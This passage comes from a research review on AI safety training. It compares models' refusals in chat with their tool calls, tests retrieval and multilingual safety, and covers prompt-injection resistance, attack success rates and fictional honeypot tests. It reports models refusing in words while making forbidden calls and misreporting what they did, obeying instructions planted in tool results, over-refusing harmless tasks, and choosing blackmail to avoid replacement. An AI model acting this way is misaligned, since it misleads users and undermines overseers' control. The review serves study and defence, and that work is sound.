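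Even the best version refused more than half of these harmless requests, but image safety training does not always cause that much over-refusal. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports that its training raised over-refusal only modestly, and that Qwen3-VL refused fewer harmless requests after this training than it did with the safety prompt.

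## Models that refuse in words but act through tools

Unlike speech and images, tools change what a model can do as well as what it reads. In a chat, an unsafe answer is text that a person still has to act on. A model with tools can move money, alter a school grade or open a patient's file by itself. It can also refuse in writing and take the action anyway in the same turn, much as children can state the gun safety rule and then pick up the gun.

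The input changes too, because the model reads a definition of each tool that gives its name, what it does and what information a call must contain. A failure with tools could therefore come from the unfamiliar input, the new kind of output or both.

### Forbidden calls alongside a written refusal

*Mind the GAP* tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had four or five mock tools that returned invented records regardless of who asked. In seven scenarios per field, the user requested data they had no right to see, and most of these requests used manipulative framing. In two others, the request was legitimate. The models were tested under three system prompts (developer instructions placed before the user's message). One was neutral,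 one added safety instructions and one encouraged tool use. With repeats and variations, there were 17,420 usable runs.

In 219 runs, even under the safety prompt, a model attempted a forbidden call and then refused in its final message. These made up about 5% of the runs with illegitimate requests, and all six models did this at least once. The share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused, or 79%.

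The scoring makes these figures hard to interpret. The benchmark checks for a refusal only in the final message, after all the tool calls. A model that opened a file, identified it as confidential and declined to pass it on gets the same score as one that took the data while claiming to refuse. In a third of the runs, the software blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial. If the model then wrote "I cannot access these records", it could count as refusing when it was only reporting the denial.

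In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. Only the checks for pharmaceuticals and infrastructure considered what the model requested. The tool descriptions included warnings that the data was sensitive, and the scoring wrongly flagged only 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests. But a model might have looked up a record to find out whether the user was allowed to see it.

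The models also had some reason to expect other software to enforce the rules, since every system prompt included instructions for what to do if a call was denied. In its written reasoning during one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to follow security practice. It then requested four secret credentials, on the grounds that the tools' access controls would determine whether it could have them. This was poor judgement, although Claude had recognised the risk.

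### The same requests in chat and with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used a design that avoids several of these problems. They put each request to five open models in three forms: as plain chat, with tools and ordinary wording, and with tools and added pressure. Each model received 384 harmful triplets, covering finance, healthcare, education and law, and 384 harmless ones.

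Twenty fixed rules checked the contents of each call. One rule flags calls that request protected health data, and another flags calls that leave out a required approval. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless tool runs. No call was executed, so a refusal could not be a reaction to a tool's output.

Their main measure is the carryover failure rate, with an unsafe call counted as a failure.

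| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Carryover failure rate, ordinary wording | Carryover failure rate, added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool calls more than twice as often. Command R's failure rate was low partly because it makes fewer tool calls in general. With ordinary wording, it made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also made calls for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

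Some models refused a request and acted on it in the same turn. A user asked Gemma to fetch a patient's record quietly, without an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not, citing privacy rules, but it also called the record tool with protected health information switched on and an invented patient number. In another run, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a call and would not execute it, but the log contained a complete call for privileged legal files. Some of these contradictions may arise because the model does not reliably distinguish describing a call from making one.

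A larger test suggests that such contradictions are common. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven open models a tool that fetches a web page, along with harmful requests that named a relevant page. Models also wrote a refusal in 33.6% of the turns in which they called the tool. The rate ranged from zero in Mistral-7B to 46.6% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Fetching a page does little harm by itself, so these calls are less serious than opening a patient's file.

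### Separating the tools from the wording

Gupta and colleagues' chat requests never mentioned tools, while the matching requests asked the model to use a particular one. Because the conditions differed in wording as well as in tools, they acknowledge that they cannot attribute the failures to the tools alone.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares a model's behaviour with and without tools, under identical prompts and rules. The task was to transfer money under a rule that capped each payment at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rule. With tools, it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed.

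This removes the difference in wording, but the two conditions still differed in how the model could fail. Without tools, only bad advice could count as a violation. The experiment also covered two models and one banking task, and it measured whether a model follows a rule during ordinary work, which is not quite the same as refusing a harmful request.

The most informative comparison introduces the changes one at a time. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used harmful requests from AgentHarm, a standard test of tool-using models. They left each request unchanged and altered only the instructions and tools around it. In one condition the system prompt described the model as an autonomous agent but offered no tools. In another the tools were visible, but the model had to answer in ordinary prose. In the last it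 had to carry out the request with the tools. The table shows how often each model refused:

| Model | Plain chat | Described as an agent | Tools visible, prose answer | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
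| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Describing the model as an agent made little consistent difference. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points compared with plain chat, even though the models were still told to answer in prose. Silent audio, another irrelevant input, similarly weakened refusals. This is one reason to include tool definitions in safety training even when the model has no use for them. Telling the models to act lowered refusals further in every case.

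The scoring method changed when the tools were introduced, which weakens the comparison. A judge model rated the answers in the first two conditions, while a program checked for the relevant tool call in the others. If the program counted a harmful prose answer without a call as a refusal, the change would have hidden failures rather than created them. In any case, the drop in the last column is too large and too consistent to be mainly a scoring effect.

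### A weaker refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from typed chat requests to their five models, then measured how far each request's activation lay along it just before the model began to respond. This signal was weaker with tools than in the matched chat in four of the models, and did not change reliably in the fifth, Llama.

A weak signal also predicted unsafe calls in all five models. To express how well, Gupta and colleagues used the AUC, which is short for "area under the curve". Pick one run at random that led to an unsafe call and one that did not. The AUC is the probability that the unsafe run had the weaker signal:

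$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{unsafe}} < s_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose three unsafe runs had signals of 1, 2 and 4, and two other runs had signals of 3 and 5. Pairing each unsafe run with each of the other two gives six pairs. The unsafe run has the weaker signal in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A useless signal would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The five models scored between 0.76 and 0.86, which is good enough for a monitor that flags suspicious runs but too low for one that blocks calls on its own.

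A signal can predict a failure without causing it. To test for a cause, Gupta and colleagues restored the signal in each tool run to its strength in the matched chat and left the rest of the activation unchanged:

$$h' = h_{\text{tool}} + (s_{\text{chat}} - s_{\text{tool}})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $s$ is the component of an activation $h$ along it. If the direction is (1, 0), the chat activation is (5, 2) and the tool activation is (2, 7), the restored activation is (5, 7).

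If the weakened signal were the whole cause, restoring it should have prevented most unsafe calls. It did so only in Gemma:

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Prevented because the model made a safe call | Prevented because it made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |

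Even the Gemma models rarely switched to a safer call. They mostly stopped making calls, and 80% to 96% of the remaining calls were still unsafe. This direction seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it chooses.

Strengthening the signal beyond its chat level had a similar effect. In Mistral, a mild increase reduced the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe calls from 27% to 17%, without reducing useful calls. But an increase strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed about nine in ten useful calls, and the same happened in Llama.

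Refusal may still have much to do with the failures. In some of these models, the direction was an unreliable way to control refusal. Removing it made Qwen refuse more typed requests, not fewer as expected. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves answers to harmless requests largely unchanged. Gupta and colleagues also restored the signal at one late layer, by which point the model may already have determined much of its response.

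Rodríguez and colleagues offer another explanation, that the models still detect harm in tool requests but need a stronger signal of it before they refuse. A direction computed from chat requests still separated harmful from harmless tool requests, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. At similar levels of harm signal, the models refused tool requests much less often than chat requests, especially when the signal was weak. In chat, most of the models refused even requests that barely registered as harmful.

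A higher threshold would explain why restoring the signal had so little effect, since a signal strong enough in chat may be too weak with tools. This remains an inference, because Rodríguez and colleagues mostly tested other models and measured a direction for harm. Their experiments also can't show which stage of training produced the difference. Still, both sets of results make it unlikely that these models simply fail to detect the harm once they have tools.

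When Nawal and colleagues asked the seven models for a harmless summary of the same web pages, the models called the tool 95% to 100% of the time. For harmful requests, they called it 8% to 90% of the time. Most of the models therefore held back somewhat, but far less than a text refusal rate would suggest.

### Safety prompts as reminders

If the models can detect the harm, a reminder might make them act on it. Gupta and colleagues repeated their test with a system prompt that stated explicit safety constraints and another that encouraged tool use. These are the carryover failure rates with ordinary wording:

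| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The safety prompt nearly eliminated the failures in Gemma, but Qwen still made an unsafe call for 39% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Mistral hardly improved. Each rate comes from at most 128 requests. The system prompt also applied to the chat runs, so the set of refused requests differs from column to column. Llama's failure rate fell by 12 points even when the prompt encouraged tool use, so differences of that size may not mean much.

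The safety prompt in *Mind the GAP* told models to check that a request was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain why they could not comply if a request seemed to violate privacy rules. It helped all six models tested. The share of illegitimate requests that led to no forbidden tool call rose from 31% to 73% in GPT-5.2, from 80% to 95% in Claude and from 21% to 38% in DeepSeek.

Here too, the models mainly made fewer calls. GPT-5.2 made no call in 67% of runs, up from 22%, while the share of safe runs among those with a call rose only from 11% to 15%. The second figure partly reflects the strict scoring, which counted few calls as safe. For many of these requests, making no call was also the right response.

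Directly instructing a model to refuse harmful requests can have almost no effect. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave three small models this instruction and tested them on AgentHarm. Refusals rose from 21.6% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from zero to 0.6% in Ministral-8B, as one would expect if Ministral-8B had never learned to refuse in agentic tasks and the prompt had no such behaviour to trigger.

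These results are consistent with the reminder prediction but don't establish it, because none of the tests gave the same prompt to a copy of the model without safety training.

More elaborate prompts can make models refuse more harmful tasks, but they can also make them refuse harmless ones. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, told GPT-4o and GPT-5 that they could write out a safety check before each action, and gave them a tool for refusing. Without any training, refusals of harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from zero to more than 90% in both models. But the models also began to refuse harmless tasks, 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5.

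GPT-5's starting refusal rate of zero is probably misleading. Before the change, it scored 0.68 on harmless tasks but only 0.11 on harmful ones, where a higher score means it completed more of the task. It must therefore have left many harmful tasks undone without the test registering a refusal. After the change, its score on harmful tasks fell only to 0.06, a much smaller improvement than the refusal rates suggest. GPT-4o's score on harmful tasks fell further, from 0.31 to 0.07.

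### Training models to refuse during tool use

Two groups have instead trained open models on agentic tasks. Zhang and colleagues started from 240 short sequences of actions that harmful projects tend to involve, such as searching for a file, downloading it and running it. They used the same sequences to generate both harmful and harmless requests, so a model could not learn to refuse certain tools or combinations of tools. The training examples paired the harmful requests with refusals and the harmless ones with completed tasks.

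Agarwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task four times, and a judge model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt's score is the sum of its comparisons:

$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i, j)$$

Here $P(i, j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers attempt $i$ to attempt $j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. An attempt that beats two others and ties with the third scores 2.5. The full reward also includes points for correct formatting and a penalty for long answers. The judge sees every tool call, so it can penalise an unsafe action that a reassuring final message would conceal.

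Both groups tested refusals on AgentHarm. The table's figures for useful work are scores on harmless AgentHarm tasks for the first three models and completion rates on a separate set of harmless tasks for the rest.

| Training and model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
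| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: Qwen3-30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 84% → 79% |

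Zhang and colleagues' training produced the larger gains and only slightly reduced the models' usefulness. Two of their three models even became better at harmless tasks, probably because the training included many examples of completing them. Functionary's refusals of harmless tasks rose to one in eight, which users would notice.

The reinforcement learning results are more mixed. Qwen2.5-7B refused 74% of harmful tasks before this training, compared with only 21.6% in Zhang and colleagues' test. This is probably because Agarwal and colleagues had already given it the optional safety check and the refusal tool, which left less room for improvement. Six repeats of the training gave refusal rates from 75% to 94%, so a single run is weak evidence of the exact improvement. The drop in useful work also seems to be chance, since useful work averaged 92% across the repeats. Phi-4 initially refused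 43% of harmless tasks, and the training made it more useful but somewhat less safe.

The explicit safety check appears to help the model refuse harmful tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without it, the model refused only 59% of them, fewer than in any of the repeated runs.

### Written refusals that reach tool calls

The practise-the-action prediction is that training on written refusals should make a model's actions somewhat safer, but less so than training that includes actions. Nawal and colleagues tested the first part by training their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in either set. The share of new harmful requests that led to a tool call fell from 90% to 28% in Mistral-Nemo-12B, from 85% to 30% in Hermes-3 and from 70% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still made about 95%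 or more of the harmless calls.

The other four models lost some or all of their ability to use the tool. Llama-3.2-3B made only 81% of harmless calls, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped making them, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of calls. Every training example ended in plain text, whether or not the request was harmful, so these models may have learned to answer every request in text. Each model was trained only once.

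Training a model to refuse in writing can therefore also make it refuse harmful tool calls, at least in some models. It is still unclear whether training on agentic examples works better, because none of these experiments trained one copy of a model on written examples and another on the same number of agentic ones. Zhang and colleagues' large gains could come from the number of examples as well as their kind.

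A model trained only to withhold tool calls could still answer harmful requests without them. Before any training, Mistral-7B called the web tool for just 8% of Nawal and colleagues' harmful requests, which made it look like the safest of the seven models. But it often answered from what it already knew, and 67% of its responses were harmful.

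## Caution towards text that tools return

Tool results, such as web pages, files and database records, can make a model less safe in two ways. The model may answer a user's harmful request more readily once it has documents in its context. It may also obey an instruction that someone wrote into a document, even if the user never asked the model to do so.

### Harmful questions with documents attached

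Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model together with the question. This tends to make answers more accurate, so one might expect it to make them safer too. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Two judge models checked the paragraphs and found no harmful answer in 94.7% of the sets. The table shows how often six of the models answered unsafely:

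| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents made unsafe answers much more likely but were rare. With documents, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 9.2% of the time overall. Harmless document sets made up 94.7% of cases and had an unsafe rate of 7.9%, so they contributed about 7.5 percentage points of the overall rate. Harmful sets contributed only about 1.7 points.

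Some unsafe answers used harmless information for a harmful purpose. In others, the model added its own knowledge, even though it was told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources doesn't trigger refusal because safety training did not cover it. Gemma seems to be an exception, but it also declined 22.2% of harmless questions about documents, while no other model declined more than 5%. Some of its safety therefore probably came from declining questions about documents too readily.

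Models that search for themselves show a similar decline. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models access to Wikipedia or the open web. On one test of harmful requests, the average refusal rate fell from 97% without retrieval to 78–83% with three search systems. Telling the models to consider safety before searching and again before answering raised it only to 85–87%. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini seemed to refuse less often under these instructions (76%, down from 85%).

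These studies compare models with and without documents, so they can't show whether the documents' subject matters or whether any added text would have the same effect. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these possibilities by asking five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

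All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the answer. When the documents only covered the same topic, three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen2.5-7B clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen said the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from its own knowledge. Harmless documents can therefore weaken refusals, but less generally than the earlier results suggested.

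Random documents made every model safer, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. In the RedVox results, by contrast, even irrelevant audio weakened refusals. But models given random documents often declined only because the documents did not contain the answer. A model that declines for that reason might comply once the search improves, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted these replies separately from refusals on safety grounds.

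Relevance also mattered more than whether a page approved of the harmful act. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had eight open models fetch real web pages and scored the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with pages on unrelated topics, 2.25 with pages that warned against the harmful act and 2.91 with pages that supported it.

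Seven of the eight models did worse with a warning page than with no page, and the difference was statistically reliable in five. The harmful details were often absent from the page, which suggests that the topic prompted the models to draw on what they already knew. In GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, warning pages raised the score by less than 0.1. The supportive and warning pages came from different sites, so other differences between them may have affected the results.

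The order of events also had a small effect. The open models averaged 2.66 when they fetched a page in response to the harmful request, and 2.44 when they fetched the same page first, for a harmless reason, and then received the harmful request. A model that has already begun to act on a request may be less likely to refuse it. However, DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern.

### Ten models and seven languages

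In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the same group (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) then examined how language affects each stage of retrieval. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would help with it. They varied the language of the request, the page and the answer separately, using English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

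The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English. In the other languages, they did so for 67.4% on average, and every model's average was higher than its English rate. The four closed models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so they were worse at telling the two kinds of request apart in Igbo. In these four models, the share of requests that led to both a fetch and a harmful answer also rose, from 17.7% in English to between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages.

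Translating only the page had no consistent effect in the eight models that allowed a fair comparison. The closed models still wrote about 95% of their answers in English, so translating the page changed little about the reply. When the instructions required an answer in the page's language, the closed models' rate of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%. The rate rose by 12.3 percentage points in Chinese and Hindi, but by only 1.4 points in Igbo and Swahili, a rise that could be chance. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model had to answer in English.

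Some of the harmless answers may have been safe only because the model did not understand the request. To check, Nawal and colleagues first tested comprehension without tools, by asking each model to state in English the goal of each request. The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% when they were in the four languages with the least online text.

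They also had a judge model sort the answers that had not counted as harmful. The table covers cases where the request was in English and the model had to answer in the language of the translated page:

| Models and answer language | Refused | Cited trouble with the language | Gave no usable answer | Harmful after all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four smallest, Chinese | 50.5% | 8.4% | 28.4% | 12.6% |
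| Four smallest, Swahili | 25.0% | 16.9% | 54.7% | 3.5% |
| Four smallest, Igbo | 8.9% | 19.3% | 69.6% | 2.2% |
| Four closed, Chinese | 76.6% | 5.8% | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| Four closed, Swahili | 90.9% | 1.5% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Four closed, Igbo | 81.3% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |

In Igbo, fewer than one in ten of the small models' harmless answers were refusals, and most of the others were harmless by accident. The closed models usually refused. No person checked the judge's categories, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the comprehension test supports the same conclusion. When requests for copyrighted text are excluded, the small models gave harmful answers less often in the four languages than in English only for requests they had not understood.

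### Who is giving the instruction

The second failure, obeying instructions in a document, is usually called prompt injection. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction to forward the user's latest email. Forwarding an email is harmless, and the model should do it if the user asks, but text in a web page doesn't have the user's authority.

Refusal training isn't enough to make a model cautious towards text that tools return, because it teaches the model to judge the content of a request. An instruction planted in a tool result may have harmless content, so the model also has to consider who wrote it. Part of the problem is too much carryover, since models trained to follow users' instructions also follow instructions in tool results. A carryover failure rate can't measure this, because it assumes that the right response is the same in both channels.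 Researchers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model follows the planted instruction.

If an instruction planted in a tool result is harmful in itself, the model's ordinary refusal behaviour would help if it carried over to tool results. If the instruction is not harmful in itself, the model has to rely on the markers that separate a tool result from the user's message. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the usual diagnosis is that language models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data or for ranking conflicting instructions.

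Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, tried to train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the application developer's first, then the user's, then those in tool results. To make training examples, they had another model insert instructions into the search results of ordinary web-browsing conversations. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without the inserted text. They also trained it to follow lower-ranked instructions that agreed with higher-ranked ones, so that it would not learn to ignore users.

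OpenAI later formalised the ranking. In the version that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used, the model considers each source in order of rank and keeps a set of acceptable replies:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $B_{i-1}$ is the set of replies that higher-ranked sources allow, and $C_i$ is the set of replies that satisfy source $i$. If the developer requires English and the user wants a summary of a page, the acceptable replies are English summaries. If the page contains an instruction to reply in French, no reply can satisfy all three sources, so the model ignores the page's instruction.

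But the page could instead ask the model to end with a link to a shop. An English summary can include a link, so under a literal reading of the rule the model should add it. The model therefore has to recognise that a page normally has no right to give it instructions, as well as ranking the sources.

Wallace and colleagues adopted the rule that a model should ignore every instruction in a tool result. This is safer, but too strict when a user asks the model to follow the installation steps on a page and so gives the page some authority. They described the rule as a first version that needed refinement.

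### Training on one source and testing on another

Wallace and colleagues trained a model to resist planted instructions, using only examples from browsing results. The model also got better at resisting instructions planted in the results of other tools. Across all the kinds of attack left out of training, its resistance improved by up to 34%. It did worse on two tests of harmless requests that resembled attacks, so it had also become somewhat too suspicious.

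Guo and colleagues found that resistance to planted instructions can carry over from much simpler tasks. They trained GPT-5-Mini to follow easily checked rules from a higher-ranked source, such as including a certain word or writing in a given data format. An attacker model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make it break the rule, and a short program checked whether it had. On an internal test of instructions planted in tool results, including attempts to make the model send malicious emails, its score rose from 0.44 to 1.00. On a public test that includes such instructions, its score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

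The perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. When people could adapt their attacks on the training tasks, they still succeeded 11.7% of the time, down from 36.2% before training. Users also liked the trained model's replies slightly less, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%. Without the training examples that penalised over-refusal, the model's average score on over-refusal tests would have been 0.83 instead of 0.95, where higher is better.

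This training also reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the developer's instructions included a safety policy, and the model remained as helpful as before. A harmful request from a user conflicts with such a policy, so training a model to rank its instructions adds a second basis for refusing it.

Newer experiments test more directly whether resistance depends on the format of the text. In *TRACER* (2026), training on attacks in tool results reduced their success from 59.4% to 15.0%. Two rounds of training on attacks in messages from other AI agents reduced average success across several formats from 53.2% to 19.4%, and the resulting model was most resistant to attacks in retrieved documents, rather than in the agent messages it was trained on. In *ToolHazard* (2026), training on three kinds of attack reduced the success of three other kinds from 37.2% to 26.9%, almost as much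 as training on all six. Resistance therefore carries over fairly well between kinds of written attack, though about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones still succeeded.

A common defence is to remind the model of the trusted instruction by repeating it after the untrusted text. This takes fewer resources than training, but it can interfere with ordinary work. In *RAISED* (2026), the reminder lowered a Gemma model's score on a test of harmless tool use from 57.0 to 33.0, while training the model to resist attacks left that score almost unchanged. Guo and colleagues found that such reminders helped the original GPT-5-Mini with little downside, but after training, the reminders added little protection and sometimes reduced it.

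### What developers report about current models

In February 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in its system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The rates varied widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A graphical interface reaches a model largely as screenshots, so the change of input channel may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differed.

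The number of attempts matters when comparing such figures. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single attempt at a strong attack succeeded against the older Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks apparently fail in some situations after almost any number of attempts and succeed after only a few in others, so a low success rate for single attempts is a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker.

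Results for Opus 5, from July 2026, are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. On a Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Some of the protection in finished products comes from outside the model. Anthropic reports that in its browser tests of Opus 4.5, which gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, the attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone and 1.4% with Anthropic's newer safeguards. The 8.0% figure is the better measure of what the model has learned.

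Progress has been uneven. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that the same system card, despite its reassuring headline, shows the model and its safeguards becoming less effective at blocking prompt injection. Both can be true if the results come from different tests, which would fit the wide variation in Opus 4.6. A commentary on the September system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that resistance to instructions in tool results has since improved.

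## Claude's chat-based safety training in autonomous work

A model that works by itself can do harm that nobody requested, because the harm serves its assigned goal. Anthropic saw this when it tested its Claude 4 models in fictional scenarios, and traced it mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the best-known test, a model handles email for a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company will soon replace it and that the man in charge of the replacement is having an affair. It can accept being replaced or threaten to expose him. Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail, and models from other developers also took harmful actions in such tests.

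Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it gives the model a tempting wrong choice. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used three, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They measured the misalignment rate, the share of runs in which the model made the harmful choice. This rate doesn't measure how often safety training fails to carry over from chat, because the tests have no matching chat request that the model refuses.

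### A return to pretraining tendencies

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded such conduct or the conduct had spread from training in other skills. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Training on chats had been enough when people used the models mostly for chat, but it gave little guidance to a model acting alone with tools, so the model reverted to tendencies from pretraining.

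On this account, Claude treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. In many science fiction stories, an AI turns on people. The pattern resembles renewal, in which a fear extinguished in one setting returns in another.

In the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 made the harmful choice considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This suggests, though not conclusively, that the trained behaviour depended partly on the model identifying with the Claude character. But the model still made the harmful choice quite often when the AI was named Claude.

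They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, followed by ordinary chat transcripts. It made fewer harmful choices than a model trained only on the chats, although none of the stories were based on blackmail or the other tests. This shows that changing what a model is trained on before its chat training can change how it later acts. It doesn't prove that Claude 4 learned its bad conduct from fiction, because the stories may have taught good conduct directly.

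Finally, misalignment fell during reinforcement learning, even in a comparison model that had no special preparation. If reinforcement learning had caused the bad conduct, we would expect misalignment to rise. However, this run used only training environments that target harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training in coding or other skills could be the cause.

### Right conduct with and without reasons

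The obvious remedy was to train on situations closely resembling those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant made the right choice, but the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

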